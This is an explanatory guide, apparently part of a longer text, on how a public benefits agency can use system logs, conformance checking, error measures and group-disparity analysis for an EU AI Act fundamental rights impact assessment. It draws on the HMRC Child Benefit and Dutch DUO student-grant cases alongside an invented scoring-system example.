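| Use by the claims office | Logins from the claims office and the debt recovery office |
| Version 2.3.1 | Version 2.3.1 until 9 October, then 2.4.0 |
| An officer reviews each flag before the agency stops a payment | 720 payments stopped before the review |

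A few database queries produce the right-hand column more exactly than any staff survey would. But the log doesn't show why any of the mismatches occurred.

### Comparing the written process with traces

The figure of 720 comes from conformance checking, which compares recorded events with a model of the process they should follow. Suppose the agency's FRIA sets out five steps for a flagged claim, and the payment system writes the trace code into its entries, so that a trace covers all five. The software lines up each trace with the written process:

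| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written process | score | – | open review | close review | send letter | stop payment |
| Trace | score | stop payment | open review | close review | send letter | – |

*A Privacy-Preserving Approach to Conformance Checking* (2026) calls an event with no matching step in the process a log move, and a step with no matching event a model move. Column 2 is a log move and column 6 is a model move. The software looks for the alignment with the fewest such moves, which here has two. Both come from one fault: the agency stopped the money before anyone had opened the case.

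According to *Reviewing Uses of Regulatory Compliance Monitoring* (2025), conformance tools usually report a list of deviations and a fitness value for the overall degree of match. A common formula divides the number of unmatched moves by the number there would be if nothing matched, and subtracts the result from 1. This trace has two unmatched moves out of a possible ten (five steps and five events), so it scores 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. If 720 of 48,000 traces have this fault and all the others match perfectly, the average is 1 − (720 × 0.2)/48,000 = 0.997. The agency could truthfully report 99.7 percent conformity even though 720 households lost their money before a review, so the assessor should ask for the list of deviations.

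Each deviation then needs an explanation. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) notes that deviations can reveal inefficiencies, regulatory violations or good practice that nobody thought of when designing the process. If officers telephone claimants before sending the letter, the call appears as a log move, and the agency may want to require the call. A model move may also mean that an officer did the step but the system failed to record it.

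The result depends on which version of the written process the assessor uses, as a British case illustrates. HMRC, the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit and has used Home Office flight records to look for claimants who had moved abroad. Staff made the decisions, so this was data matching, not an automated decision system, but an AI deployment can change in the same way. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), staff in the 2024 pilot first searched payroll tax records for signs that the person still worked in the UK. That check removed 12 percent of the matches before anybody received a letter. For the rollout in August 2025, HMRC had to use temporary staff, judged the check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. It suspended payments to 23,794 claimants, then ran a simplified check that autumn and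 cleared 5,327 of them.

Every case in the rollout would have shown a missing check when compared with the pilot's process, but would have matched the new work instructions perfectly, because staff had agreed on the change at a workshop in May 2025. The benefits agency should therefore compare its traces with the process described in the FRIA, even if managers have since rewritten the instructions.

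### Uses outside the intended purpose or outside the log

On each of the three Sunday nights, the agency's system scored about 1,500 claims, most of them several years old. The log has no field for purpose, but the age of the claims, the hour and the size of the batch suggest that somebody was searching old files. If the provider built the score for new claims, scoring old ones is outside the intended purpose, and Article 26(1) requires the agency to follow the instructions for use. Those instructions must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances in which "reasonably foreseeable misuse" may create risks to rights, so the agency can check whether the provider warned about scoring old claims.

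A change of purpose can change the agency's legal role. For example, a team might start using a tool that sorts incoming post, and isn't high-risk, to pick claims for fraud checks. If the new purpose makes the system high-risk, the agency takes on the duties of a provider under Article 25(1)(c) (Osborne Clarke's consolidated text).

Staff in the debt recovery office logged in and looked up scores but closed no reviews, so whatever they decided is recorded elsewhere, if at all. They may have used the scores to choose which debtors to pursue first.

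New Orleans police used face recognition much more extensively outside official channels. For at least two years, officers used information from Project NOLA, a private camera network that sent alerts to their phones through an app, according to Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI* (2025). The police paused this in April 2025. The ACLU, a US civil liberties organisation, reports that Project NOLA had no contract with the police and that officers also communicated with its staff by phone, text and email. Agaro (2025), in *Project Dystopia*, considers the practice a clear violation of a 2022 city ordinance that limited face recognition to searches in specific violent-crime cases. A complete and accurate register of officially requested searches could have omitted all of these alerts.

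To find such uses, an assessor has to start from decisions instead of scores. The agency could draw 100 stopped payments and 100 debt letters at random and ask the responsible officers what they looked at. It can also list exports to spreadsheets and score lookups that weren't followed by a review. Officers will probably answer more openly if the person asking is not their manager.

### Counting events and counting people

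The table's 48,000 scoring events match the forecast of 4,000 a month, but in the invented example they concern only 30,000 applicants. The software scores a claim again after each correction, some people claim again after moving house, and the Sunday runs added old claims.

| Times scored | Applicants | Scoring events |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Twice | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| Four times | 4,000 | 16,000 |
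| Total | 30,000 | 48,000 |

A third of the events come from 13 percent of the applicants. Suppose 15 percent of the events, or 7,200, led to a flag. If each flag was for a different person, the system flagged 24 percent of applicants once. If every flag was for someone the system scored four times and flagged every time, it flagged 6 percent of applicants, or 1,800 people, four times each. The flag rate is 15 percent in both cases. To find out which case is closer to what happened, the agency has to count flags per person, which requires a reliable way to link claim numbers to people.

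When analysts organise a log by one unit, such as invoices or people, an event that belongs to several of those units appears several times, and an event that belongs to none disappears. *Discovering Object-Centric Petri Nets* (2020), a paper on business process analysis, calls these problems convergence and deficiency. *IBM Multilevel Process Mining vs de facto Object-Centric Process Mining approaches* (2025) gives the example of one payment that covers several invoices, so that a log organised by invoice contains more payments than the firm received. *Advancements and Challenges in Object-Centric Process Mining* (2023) describes a purchase request that never becomes an order and so goes unnoticed in a log organised by order. In the agency's log, one score for a couple's joint claim becomes two when an analyst counts by person, and a call from somebody who asks about the benefit but never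 applies is lost when the analyst counts by claim.

HMRC's figures show how much the choice of unit matters. HMRC received 40,537 matches, opened 23,794 enquiries and, by April 2026, had confirmed 9,010 claimants as ineligible. Another 14,156 were either eligible or cleared by the employment check. None of these figures include children. Child Benefit goes to about 6.9 million families with 11.7 million children, or 1.7 per family. If the families under enquiry were of average size, the suspensions affected roughly 40,000 children.

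### People the log leaves out

Dependants are the easiest omission to correct. The benefits agency's claim forms probably record how many people live in each household, and adding up those numbers gives a fair estimate.

People deterred from applying are harder to count. If self-employed tenants hear that others like them wait weeks for their rent money, some will stop claiming, and the log will contain fewer self-employed people. Analysts of hiring have the same problem. US employers measure adverse impact on protected groups by selection rates, but *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) notes that employer actions discouraging certain groups from applying may also be relevant. The agency can compare claims with a survey-based estimate of how many households qualify. Suppose the estimate is 5,000 self-employed households, and claims from them fall from 3,000 to 2,400 in the year after launch.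 The 600 missing households may have been deterred or may have earned more that year, and the agency would have to ask some of them to find out.

People wrongly matched to someone else's record appear in the log, but nothing marks the match as wrong. HMRC's flight data included misattributed travel records. It also included bookings for cancelled trips, because airlines submit passenger details before departure. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* reports that one mother was in hospital with sepsis and never checked in for a flight she was recorded as taking. If the benefits agency's income register returns another person's wages, the score entry will look like any other. The person who earned those wages may be affected too, because their income is now in a stranger's file.

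### Building the list of affected groups

The agency therefore has to build the list for element (c) largely from other sources, usually starting with caseload statistics. Before its rollout, HMRC noted that women, minority ethnic groups and non-UK nationals were over-represented among Child Benefit claimants. It also estimated that eligible claimants caught by the enquiries would make up less than 1 percent of recipients, though 1 percent of 6.9 million families is 69,000.

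Caseload statistics describe who claims, but errors in the data can affect a group that no statistical table lists. For example, some people flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Ireland, across the land border, so the flight data recorded their departure but not their return. About 800 claimants in the rollout lived in Northern Ireland, and the National Audit Office found that eligible claimants there were more likely to be flagged. The agency can find such groups in advance by asking whose circumstances each data source will get wrong. An income register may be out of date for seasonal workers, or may split the records of someone who has changed their name.

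Front-line staff often know whose papers arrive late and why. Census and survey data help describe people who qualify for benefits but don't claim them. Organisations of affected people can add what staff and statisticians miss. ECNL's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* suggests that in welfare and fraud-detection systems, migrant organisations can point out language barriers, mismatched documents, informal housing and biased proxies that increase false positives.

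For each group, the agency should record the source, the estimated size and the reason for expecting an effect. If it doesn't know the size, it should write "unknown". HMRC could not tell the auditors how many people had received its 14-page form for travellers to Europe because it could not easily extract the data, though it believed these people were the majority. Many logs also have no field for group membership, which limits later comparison of error rates between groups.

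### When a change should trigger an update

The agency must notice changes to meet its duty under Article 27(2) to update the FRIA. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) recommends an update after any material change in the model, the provider or the context. Telemetry can alert the agency to many such changes if someone has decided in advance what should raise an alert.

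| Change | Sign in the telemetry | Choice the agency has to make | Question that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | The version field changes | Whether every new version prompts a review | Does it flag different people? |
| Shift in inputs | Claims differ from those in a baseline period | Which fields, which baseline, how large a difference | Does the score still work for these claims? |
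| Rise in volume | More scores, flags or calls each week | What level, and for how many weeks | Do officers still have time for each case? |
| New user group | Logins from an office the FRIA doesn't mention | Whether a single login is enough | What does that office do with the scores? |

A new version is the easiest change to detect. The instructions for use must list any changes the provider planned at its original conformity assessment, so the agency can check whether version 2.4.0 is among them. Even a planned change may affect claimants differently. The version number may also not reflect changes in components the provider buys from others. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes how providers that build on another company's general-purpose model can lack technical information about it, which weakens the deployer's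 oversight. If the scoring software uses such a model to read payslips, the agency should ask for the log to include that model's version as well.

Changes in inputs are easier to miss. Between HMRC's pilot and its rollout, the period covered by the travel data grew, unplanned, from 12 months to five years. HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun, because the share of claimants matched stayed about the same, so an alert on that share would not have been triggered. Logging the start and end dates of the data would have shown the change on the first day.

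Standard measures of drift can also miss a shift that matters. Banks often monitor credit scores with the population stability index, which adds up (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p*/*q*) over all categories, where *q* is a category's old share and *p* its new one. By a common rule of thumb, values under 0.1 need no action. If the share of self-employed claimants doubles from 10 to 20 percent, the index is 0.1 × ln(2) + (−0.1) × ln(0.8/0.9), or about 0.08. The agency would get no alert, even though the share of claims from people whose income the register describes badly has doubled. Under Article 26(4), deployers that control the input data must keep it sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reads that duty as ostensibly static but open to a somewhat more dynamic interpretation, so the agency should not rely on it to require regular checks.

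HMRC's weekly figures show how much can depend on the exact alert threshold. Calls from claimants rose from 4 percent of active enquiries in the week of 15 September 2025 to 13 percent two weeks later. HMRC recognised the problem around mid-October. An alert at 9 percent would have gone off in mid-August, based on 85 calls. An alert at 12 percent would have gone off in the week of 29 September, before about 14,000 further suspensions. An alert at 15 percent would have gone off only in the last week of October, when HMRC was already halting new enquiries. Complaints about Child Benefit as a whole, which HMRC could also track, did not rise.

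Low thresholds also produce more false alarms. If the agency checks 20 measures every week, and each has a 1 percent chance of crossing its threshold by accident, it should expect about ten false alarms a year. Staff who have investigated several of these may start to ignore alarms.

Crossing a threshold, wherever the agency sets it, doesn't prove that the assessment is now wrong. The number of scores may double because a neighbouring town has joined the scheme, with the same kinds of claimants, enough extra officers and the same risks. The FRIA then needs a new figure under element (b) and perhaps nothing else. Conversely, the claimants from Northern Ireland made up about 3 percent of HMRC's enquiries, too few to change most totals much, but the process still needed to change for them. An alert should therefore require a named person to decide which of the six elements still hold and write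 down why.

The agency can also cap volume, so that use cannot grow past the limit until someone decides to raise it. When HMRC resumed in March 2026, it limited itself to 50 new enquiries a week, with a separate team checking the handling of every case, and raised the limit to 100 in the second half of April.

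## Measuring errors and unequal treatment

Once the benefits agency has listed the groups it may affect, it can estimate the probability of harm, which is the measurable part of element (d). This means estimating how often the system flags correct claims or misses incorrect ones, and whether these errors affect some groups more than others. The log records every score and flag, but it doesn't show which flags were right or, in most cases, who belongs to which group. The agency has to get that information from other sources.

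### Four measures of error

Suppose the system scores 10,000 applicants once each and flags 1,000 of them. Investigators check all 1,000 claims and find that 300 are irregular, meaning they contain an error or fraud that changes the payment. The other 700 flags are false positives, or flags on claims that were in order. A false negative is an irregular claim that the system did not flag.

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 30 percent. Recall is the share of all irregular claims that the system flags. Nobody can calculate recall yet because nobody has checked the 9,000 unflagged claims.

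| Measure | Meaning | What the agency needs besides the log |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | Flagged claims that were in order | The result of a proper check on each flagged claim |
| False negatives | Irregular claims without a flag | The results of checks on unflagged claims |
| Precision | Irregular flagged claims ÷ all flagged claims | Check results for all flagged claims, or for a random sample of them |
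| Recall | Irregular flagged claims ÷ all irregular claims | Check results for flagged claims and for a random sample of unflagged ones |

An upheld flag in the log records only an officer's decision to ask for more documents, though it can be mistaken for a check result. Officers upheld 570 of 600 flags in March 2028, and an agency that treats every upheld flag as an irregular claim will report a precision of 95 percent. Whether those claims were irregular depends on what the documents show, and that information is in the case files.

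Case files can also be misleading. The agency may close a case as irregular because the claimant never sent the papers, although she may have been in hospital. Suppose 100 of the 300 irregular claims were closed this way. The agency has then confirmed only 200, so the precision is somewhere between 20 and 30 percent. Recording "no reply" as a separate outcome shows how many cases are uncertain.

### The selective labels problem

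The agency learns the outcome only for claims it acted on. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the system's own decisions determine which cases get a label such as "irregular" or "in order". The 9,000 unflagged claims went straight to payment, so the agency's records will show almost no missed cases, whether the true number is 5 or 500.

This gap can carry over into later versions. If the provider trains version 2.4.0 on the irregular claims that the agency found with version 2.3.1, the new version will learn mainly from the kinds of claim that the old one sent to officers. It may then score well when tested against the agency's records because it repeats the old version's choices.

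To estimate what the system missed, the agency has to check some unflagged claims at random. Suppose officers examine 200 of the 9,000 as thoroughly as the flagged ones, without knowing the scores, and find 4 irregular claims. That is 2 percent, which suggests that the system missed about 180 irregular claims. Recall is then 300 out of 480, or about 62 percent.

This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only four cases. The 95 percent interval, the range of true rates reasonably consistent with this result, runs from about 0.5 to 5 percent. That means roughly 50 to 450 missed claims and a recall between 40 and 86 percent, so the agency can't tell whether the system finds most irregular claims. If officers checked 800 claims and found 16 irregular, the estimate would stay the same, but recall would lie between about half and three quarters. However, the agency would have to examine another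 600 households, nearly all of which had done nothing wrong. It can reduce the burden by continuing to pay them during the check, but it has to judge whether the extra certainty is worth the intrusion.

The false positive rate, the share of correct claims that the system flags, is much more certain. The system flagged 700 of about 9,520 correct claims, or 7.4 percent. If it missed 50 or 450 claims instead of 180, the rate would change only to 7.3 or 7.6 percent, because nearly all claims are correct either way. The agency can therefore write with some confidence that an applicant with a correct claim has about a 1 in 14 chance of a flag. However, 70 percent of flags are wrong. Readers would get very different impressions from each figure alone, so the assessment should give both and say what each is a share of.

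Overall accuracy is less useful than any of these measures. The system in this example is right about 91 percent of the time, counting both correct flags and correct decisions not to flag. A program that never flagged anyone would be right 95 percent of the time. If the provider's instructions for use give a single accuracy figure, the agency should also ask for precision, recall and the share of irregular claims in the test data.

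A pilot that hides the scores from officers avoids part of the problem, because it produces outcomes for both flagged and unflagged claims. However, those outcomes are only as reliable as the officers' ordinary checks.

### Why a log without group data cannot show a disparity

Now suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants belong to a group B, for example people born outside Europe, and that the log has no field for this. The overall flag rate is 10 percent. All of the following are possible:

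| Flagged in group B (1,000 people) | Flagged among the rest (9,000 people) | Overall flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (0%) | 1,000 (11%) | 10% |
| 100 (10%) | 900 (10%) | 10% |
| 190 (19%) | 810 (9%) | 10% |
| 1,000 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 10% |

Each row would produce the same log. More months of data or a better dashboard would not help, because the log does not record who belongs to B.

Leaving the characteristic out of the system doesn't prevent a disparity, because other data can act as a proxy. A proxy is an apparently neutral fact that correlates with group membership, such as a postcode or a type of job.

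The agency can make some comparisons immediately, because it probably has every applicant's date of birth and sex. EU data protection law does not count age or gender among the "special categories" of personal data. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) explains that these categories include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, and that the law restricts their collection. Organisations therefore often lack the data they need to look for some of the most serious kinds of discrimination.

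### Comparing the remedies

The agency could ask applicants to state their background voluntarily. This respects how they describe themselves, and it may be the only direct source for characteristics that no register contains, such as religion in many countries. But someone whose rent money has just stopped may not want to tell the agency where her parents were born. If the agency asks on the claim form, before any score exists, a flag can't affect the answer, but applicants may fear that their answer will affect the decision.

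An agency can avoid that choice by having a national statistics office link the data. The agency sends the office a list of applicants and flags, and the office matches it with the population register. The office returns only totals for each group, so nobody at the agency learns any individual's background. The office's categories limit what these totals can show. Statistics Netherlands, for example, does not separately track people whose grandparents migrated, so the Dutch audit described below counted them as being of Dutch origin.

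Inferring people's group from proxies, such as surnames or neighbourhoods, needs no new data from applicants, but it puts some people in the wrong group. If these mistakes are unrelated to who gets flagged, they usually make a real disparity look smaller, because each group now contains members of the other. If the proxy is related to the score, the disparity can look larger or smaller than it is. For example, a neighbourhood proxy is risky when the system uses addresses, because it may partly measure the effect of the address.

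The table shows the rates the agency would measure if the true rates were 19 percent for group B and 9 percent for the rest.

| Source of group data | Assumed flaw | Measured for B | Measured for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linkage | None | 19% | 9% |
| Self-report | 60 percent of people answer, but only 30 percent of flagged members of B | 10.5% | 9% |
| Surnames | The method finds 80 percent of B and wrongly adds 5 percent of the rest | 15.4% | 9.2% |

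With these invented response rates, self-reported data show almost none of the disparity. Linkage is best where a good register exists and the office agrees to do the linking. An agency that has to use another method should state that method's likely error next to the result.

### What the AI Act allows since 2026

The agency may also process sensitive data itself to look for bias. The 2024 text of the AI Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The new Article 4a, in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, extends it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The reason, according to Recital 9 of the European Union's amending regulation, is that harmful biases can also result from what deployers do.

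A deployer may use special categories of data only as far as this is strictly necessary to detect and correct biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Ordinary data protection law continues to apply. The agency must also meet six conditions:

- (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
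- (b) Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and the agency applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- (c) Only authorised people bound by confidentiality have access, and the agency controls and documents that access.
- (d) No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- (e) The agency deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
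- (f) The agency's processing records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

Condition (a) affects the choice between the remedies, because the agency will struggle to show that it needs individual records if the statistics office can supply anonymous totals that answer the question. Condition (d), read literally, also keeps the individual records from the provider and an outside auditor, who would have to work from totals. Condition (e) may force the agency to collect the data again for next year's comparison, so it should keep the group totals. The EU's data protection bodies had argued for strict limits of this kind in a joint opinion in January 2026, according to the National Law Review.

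Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, points out that the amendment creates no obligation to look for bias. The Act does require providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, but a deployer that has never measured anything can still truthfully write that it "has no evidence of unequal treatment". A reviewer should ask what the agency measured, and if it measured nothing, the assessment should say "not measured".

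### The Dutch student-grant checks

The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, selected people for fraud checks for more than ten years without data on the characteristic that mattered most. The Netherlands pays a grant to students who live away from their parents, and DUO checked whether recipients really did. Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024), a letter from the education minister to parliament, describes four steps:

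1. A computer gave every recipient risk points for age, type of education and distance from the parents' home, and sorted them into six categories.
2. DUO staff went through the resulting list and decided whom to visit.
3. An outside firm visited the students' homes or made enquiries in the neighbourhood.
4. DUO assessed the firm's report and could reclaim the grant and impose a fine.

The profile, which involved no machine learning, gave more points to vocational students, younger students and those registered as living close to their parents. DUO's records could show each student's points, selection, visit and fine, but had no field for migration background.

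Journalists made the disparity public. Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* (2023) reports on a survey of 70 lawyers, 32 of whom shared information. Those 32 had defended students in 376 court cases about the grant, and the student had a migrant background in 367 of them (98 percent). The survey was weak evidence about the selection process, because lawyers see only the students who go to court and more than half of the lawyers approached gave no information. It still justified a proper investigation. The minister stopped the selection process at once, and DUO changed to random checks.

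The first official study, by the consultancy PwC, had no data on individual students' backgrounds, so it used migration statistics by postcode. It concluded that DUO had probably checked applicants in neighbourhoods with many residents of migrant background more often than the profile would predict. The government apologised for indirect discrimination on 1 March 2024 on the basis of that finding. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) notes that hard figures on the students' own backgrounds were still missing.

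Statistics Netherlands linked DUO's lists to data on where students and their parents were born. In May 2024, it supplied totals for 1,401 groups, rounded to the nearest ten and covering more than 300,000 grant recipients. The NGO Algorithm Audit then compared the groups at each step of the process. The results are in its *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* ("preventing bias", 2024).

In 2014, 22 percent of the 248,650 recipients had a non-European migration background, meaning that they or a parent were born outside Europe. The profile put these students in a high-risk category 2.0 times as often as students of Dutch origin, and staff selected them for a visit 6.2 times as often. Based on the published totals, staff selected about 3.2 percent of students with a non-European background and 0.5 percent of those of Dutch origin. Students with a non-European background were also 3.0 times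 as likely to have a visit that found no misuse.

Most of the disparity arose when staff selected students, after the profile had assigned risk categories. Among students in a high-risk category, staff selected those with a non-European background 5.5 times as often as those of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. The work instructions may have contributed, for example by exempting student houses from visits, but the study did not investigate what caused the disparity at this step.

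An audit of the profile alone could have missed the disparity in who was selected in 2019. By then, most recipients were vocational students, because the grant had ended for new students in higher education. Students with a non-European background were slightly less likely than those of Dutch origin to be placed in a high-risk category (0.9 times as likely), partly because many of them were in a separate "unknown" category for students whose parents' address DUO did not have. Staff still selected students with a non-European background 3.6 times as often as those of Dutch origin. Checking only the appeals would also have been misleading, because objections succeeded equally often for every group, even though 79 to 85 percent of the students who lodged them had a non-European background.

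The linked data also showed which criteria in the profile acted as proxies for a non-European background. In 2014, 63 percent of students at the lowest vocational levels had a non-European background, compared with 13 percent at universities. The share was over 40 percent among students living within a kilometre of their parents and 11 percent among those living more than 50 kilometres away. Age partly offset the disparity, because the profile gave younger students more points and students with a non-European background were older on average.

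Holstege and colleagues later tested whether an auditor could have found the problem without any data on origin. Their software starts with all students in one cluster and repeatedly splits the cluster in which the high-risk label varies most. It then tests on a separate part of the data whether the most unusual cluster really differs from everyone else. The cluster with the highest rate of high-risk labels contained more vocational students, more who lived near their parents, and more aged 15 to 18 or 25 to 50. This was partly to be expected, since the profile calculated its scores from the same characteristics. An agency can use the method to decide where to look, but only the linked data showed that this cluster matched the students with a non-European background.

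Algorithm Audit concluded that DUO's data cannot show whether students with a non-European background misused the grant more often than other students. The published 2014 totals imply that about 60 percent of visits to these students ended in a finding of misuse, against about 17 percent of visits to all other students, which seems to favour the system. But outcomes existed only for the students DUO had selected, and its staff had selected the two groups at very different rates. The findings of misuse were also DUO's own, and the study could not examine whether the visits themselves were biased. Some of the findings were wrong, since DUO was losing one in four court cases over alleged misuse, according to Erasmus Magazine.

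In October 2024 a court in Overijssel annulled DUO's decision against one student. It ruled that DUO had obtained its evidence unlawfully because the selection process was indirectly discriminatory. In November 2024 the minister announced that DUO would reverse all fines and repayment demands that resulted from the selection process between 2012 and June 2023. This covered about 10,000 students and would cost over €47 million, excluding administrative costs. The Dutch data protection authority also found that month that DUO had violated data protection law (DataGuidance's *Netherlands*).

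In April 2026, the state accepted liability for damage as well. A second letter with the same title, Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026), reports that almost 25,000 students have been selected for a visit since 2012. Those who had to repay money or pay a fine will get an offer of €2,000 plus interest, and those who only had a visit will get €500. The ministry expects to spend €80 million, about half of it on administration, and to finish in 2030. It accepts that some of the money will go to students who had misused the grant, because DUO obtained the evidence against them unlawfully too.

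In 2026, a Dutch state commission on discrimination and racism cited DUO when it advised the government to stop profiling people in this way and to use random samples or check everyone, as Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026) reports. Random checks also avoid the selective labels problem, since every recipient is equally likely to have an outcome on record, but they will usually find fewer irregular cases per visit than an effective profile.

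### What small samples can show

DUO carried out random checks in 2014 and 2017. The samples were large enough to show that age and level of education predicted misuse too poorly to justify using them, but too small to compare rates of misuse by origin. A sample large enough to answer one question in an assessment may therefore be too small to answer another.

Small samples are most misleading when they contain no errors. Suppose the benefits agency draws 300 scored claims at random, checks whether the income register returned the right person's wages, and finds no mismatch. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding none in 300 is (1 − *p*)^300, which is about 5 percent when *p* is 1 percent. A higher error rate would produce at least one mismatch more than 95 percent of the time, so the agency can reasonably write "below about 1 percent", but not "no errors". One percent of the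 48,000 scores in the system's first year would be 480 scores based on the wrong person's income.

If a sample contains no errors, dividing 3 by the sample size gives a rough upper limit on the error rate. If an agency checks 300 claims and finds no errors, the rate is probably below about 1 percent. If only 30 of those claims came from group B, the rate for B is probably below about 10 percent, a much weaker finding. These estimates hold only if the agency chose the claims at random and the checker would have noticed an error.

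Disparities in small groups can also arise by chance. Suppose the system flags 10 percent of applicants whatever their background. In a group of 40 people, the agency should expect 4 flags, but about one time in ten it will see 7 or more, which is a flag rate of at least 17.5 percent. If it compares 20 such groups, it should expect about two of them to reach that rate even if the system treats all of them alike. A common safeguard, which Holstege and colleagues also use, is the Bonferroni correction. It divides the usual 5 percent significance threshold by the number of comparisons, so with 20 groups a result counts only if chance would produce it less than 0.25 percent of the time. With this stricter threshold, the agency will miss more real disparities in small groups.

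Chance cannot plausibly explain 190 flags among the 1,000 members of group B when the rate for everyone else is 9 percent. Last year's rates also have no sampling error, because they cover everyone. For this reason, Algorithm Audit ran no significance tests on DUO's full 2014 population. There is uncertainty, however, when the agency uses last year's rates to predict next year's.

### From a disparity to its cause and to the law

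Even a large and certain disparity does not establish its cause. Suppose the system flags 25 percent of new claims and 5 percent of renewals in every group. New claims make up 70 percent of group B's claims but only 20 percent of everyone else's. The system would then flag 19 percent of group B's claims and 9 percent of everyone else's, entirely because group B files a larger share of new claims.

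| | New claims | Renewals | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B | 70% of claims, flagged at 25% | 30% of claims, flagged at 5% | 19% |
| The rest | 20% of claims, flagged at 25% | 80% of claims, flagged at 5% | 9% |

The whole disparity comes from the mix of claims. The same totals could arise if the income register were less accurate for people in group B, if their claims were more often irregular, or if the score used a proxy for their background. To tell these explanations apart, the agency has to compare similar claims, verify the source data and use the results of random checks.

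Finding a neutral explanation does not clear the agency, because EU law recognises indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, even if no one intended it. Holstege and colleagues cite a case in which the EU's Court of Justice found indirect discrimination in a Spanish pension scheme that treated part-time workers differently. More than 80 percent of part-time workers in Spain were women. DUO's three criteria were also apparently neutral.

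Such a practice can still be lawful if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. DUO's aim of preventing misuse was legitimate, but the minister concluded that the disparity was unjustified. According to the Ministerie van OCW, the selection process was not based on validated research and had not been properly evaluated and corrected afterwards. Officials had also failed to act on earlier warnings about its possible effects.

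The same test would apply to how the benefits agency treats new claims. A random check might find that 5 percent of new claims and 1 percent of renewals are irregular, which would support checking new claims more often. If it found 2 percent in both, the agency would have no good reason to flag new claims five times as often. As deployer, the agency would still have to decide whether a criterion that predicts errors is worth its effect on group B, and which fairness measure to use when they conflict. A court may later disagree with its decisions.

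The agency can therefore report as a finding in its FRIA that the system flagged 19 percent of applicants in group B and 9 percent of the others, along with the source of the group data. Flag rates cannot establish that the system does not discriminate, which is a legal conclusion.

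## Judging severity, necessity and proportionality

Suppose the benefits agency has measured its errors properly and found that the system flags 4 percent of correct claims. If about 3,800 of the 4,000 claims it scores each month are correct, it wrongly flags 152 households a month. A flag that leads only to a letter asking for a payslip takes each of them perhaps an hour to deal with. A flag that stops the rent money for three weeks will make some of them borrow and put others in arrears, and one or two may lose their flats. In both cases, the log contains the same `result=flag` entry and the false positive rate is 4 percent.

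Once the agency knows the rate, it still has to judge how severe the harm is, whether the aim justifies it, and whether a less harmful method would achieve the same aim.

### Rating each right separately

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) gives a method for rating such harms. Mantelero prepared this note for the European Commission's research department in May 2026, for researchers who apply for EU funding. It is ethics advice rather than official EU guidance, so the agency is free to use another method.

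The assessor gives four ratings to each right that the system may affect. Likelihood combines probability (how likely the harm is) and exposure (how many people it could reach). Severity combines gravity (how bad the harm would be) and effort (how hard it would be to overcome and reverse). Likelihood and severity then determine the overall level of risk for that right, which is low, medium, high or very high. These four levels leave no middle option for an undecided assessor to choose.

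The method produces no numerical score and no average across rights, according to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026). In an average, low risks to some rights could offset a very high risk to another. Suppose the agency rates the risk to privacy and to data protection as low, to the right to a remedy as medium, and to housing assistance as very high. Scored as 1, 1, 2 and 4, these risks average 2, or "medium", even though careful handling of a family's data does nothing to protect it from eviction. Multiplying likelihood by severity causes a similar problem, because a near-certain nuisance (4 × 1) gets the same score as an improbable eviction (1 × 4).

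In the 2024 article that underlies the method, Mantelero also leaves the balancing of rights and interests to a later stage. If the agency deducts the expected savings from fraud detection while rating severity, a reviewer cannot later see how serious the agency thought the harm was.

The Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, released a free desktop program for the same kind of assessment in October 2026. The user describes the system, selects the affected rights, enters the four ratings for each, adds measures to reduce the risk, and gets a recalculated "residual" risk (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). APDCAT warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters. Mantelero also led the working group behind the Catalan model, so a match between the tool's result and the Commission note's is not independent confirmation.

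Telemetry can inform all four ratings, but it cannot complete any of them:

| Rating | What telemetry can supply | What someone still has to find out or decide |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | How often a flag leads to a stopped payment | Which flags were wrong; whether 4 percent counts as "low" |
| Exposure | How many claims the agency stops each month | How many dependants each claim supports; which group to measure against |
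| Gravity | How much money the agency withheld, and for how long | What the household went without |
| Effort | Days from a complaint to the restored payment | Whether the back payment undid the harm |

The choice of group can greatly change the exposure rating. The 152 households are a small share of all claimants, but if 30 of them belong to the 60 claimants who were in hospital that month and couldn't answer a letter, the system wrongly flagged half of that group. The agency should therefore rate exposure for each group on its list of affected people as well as for everyone together.

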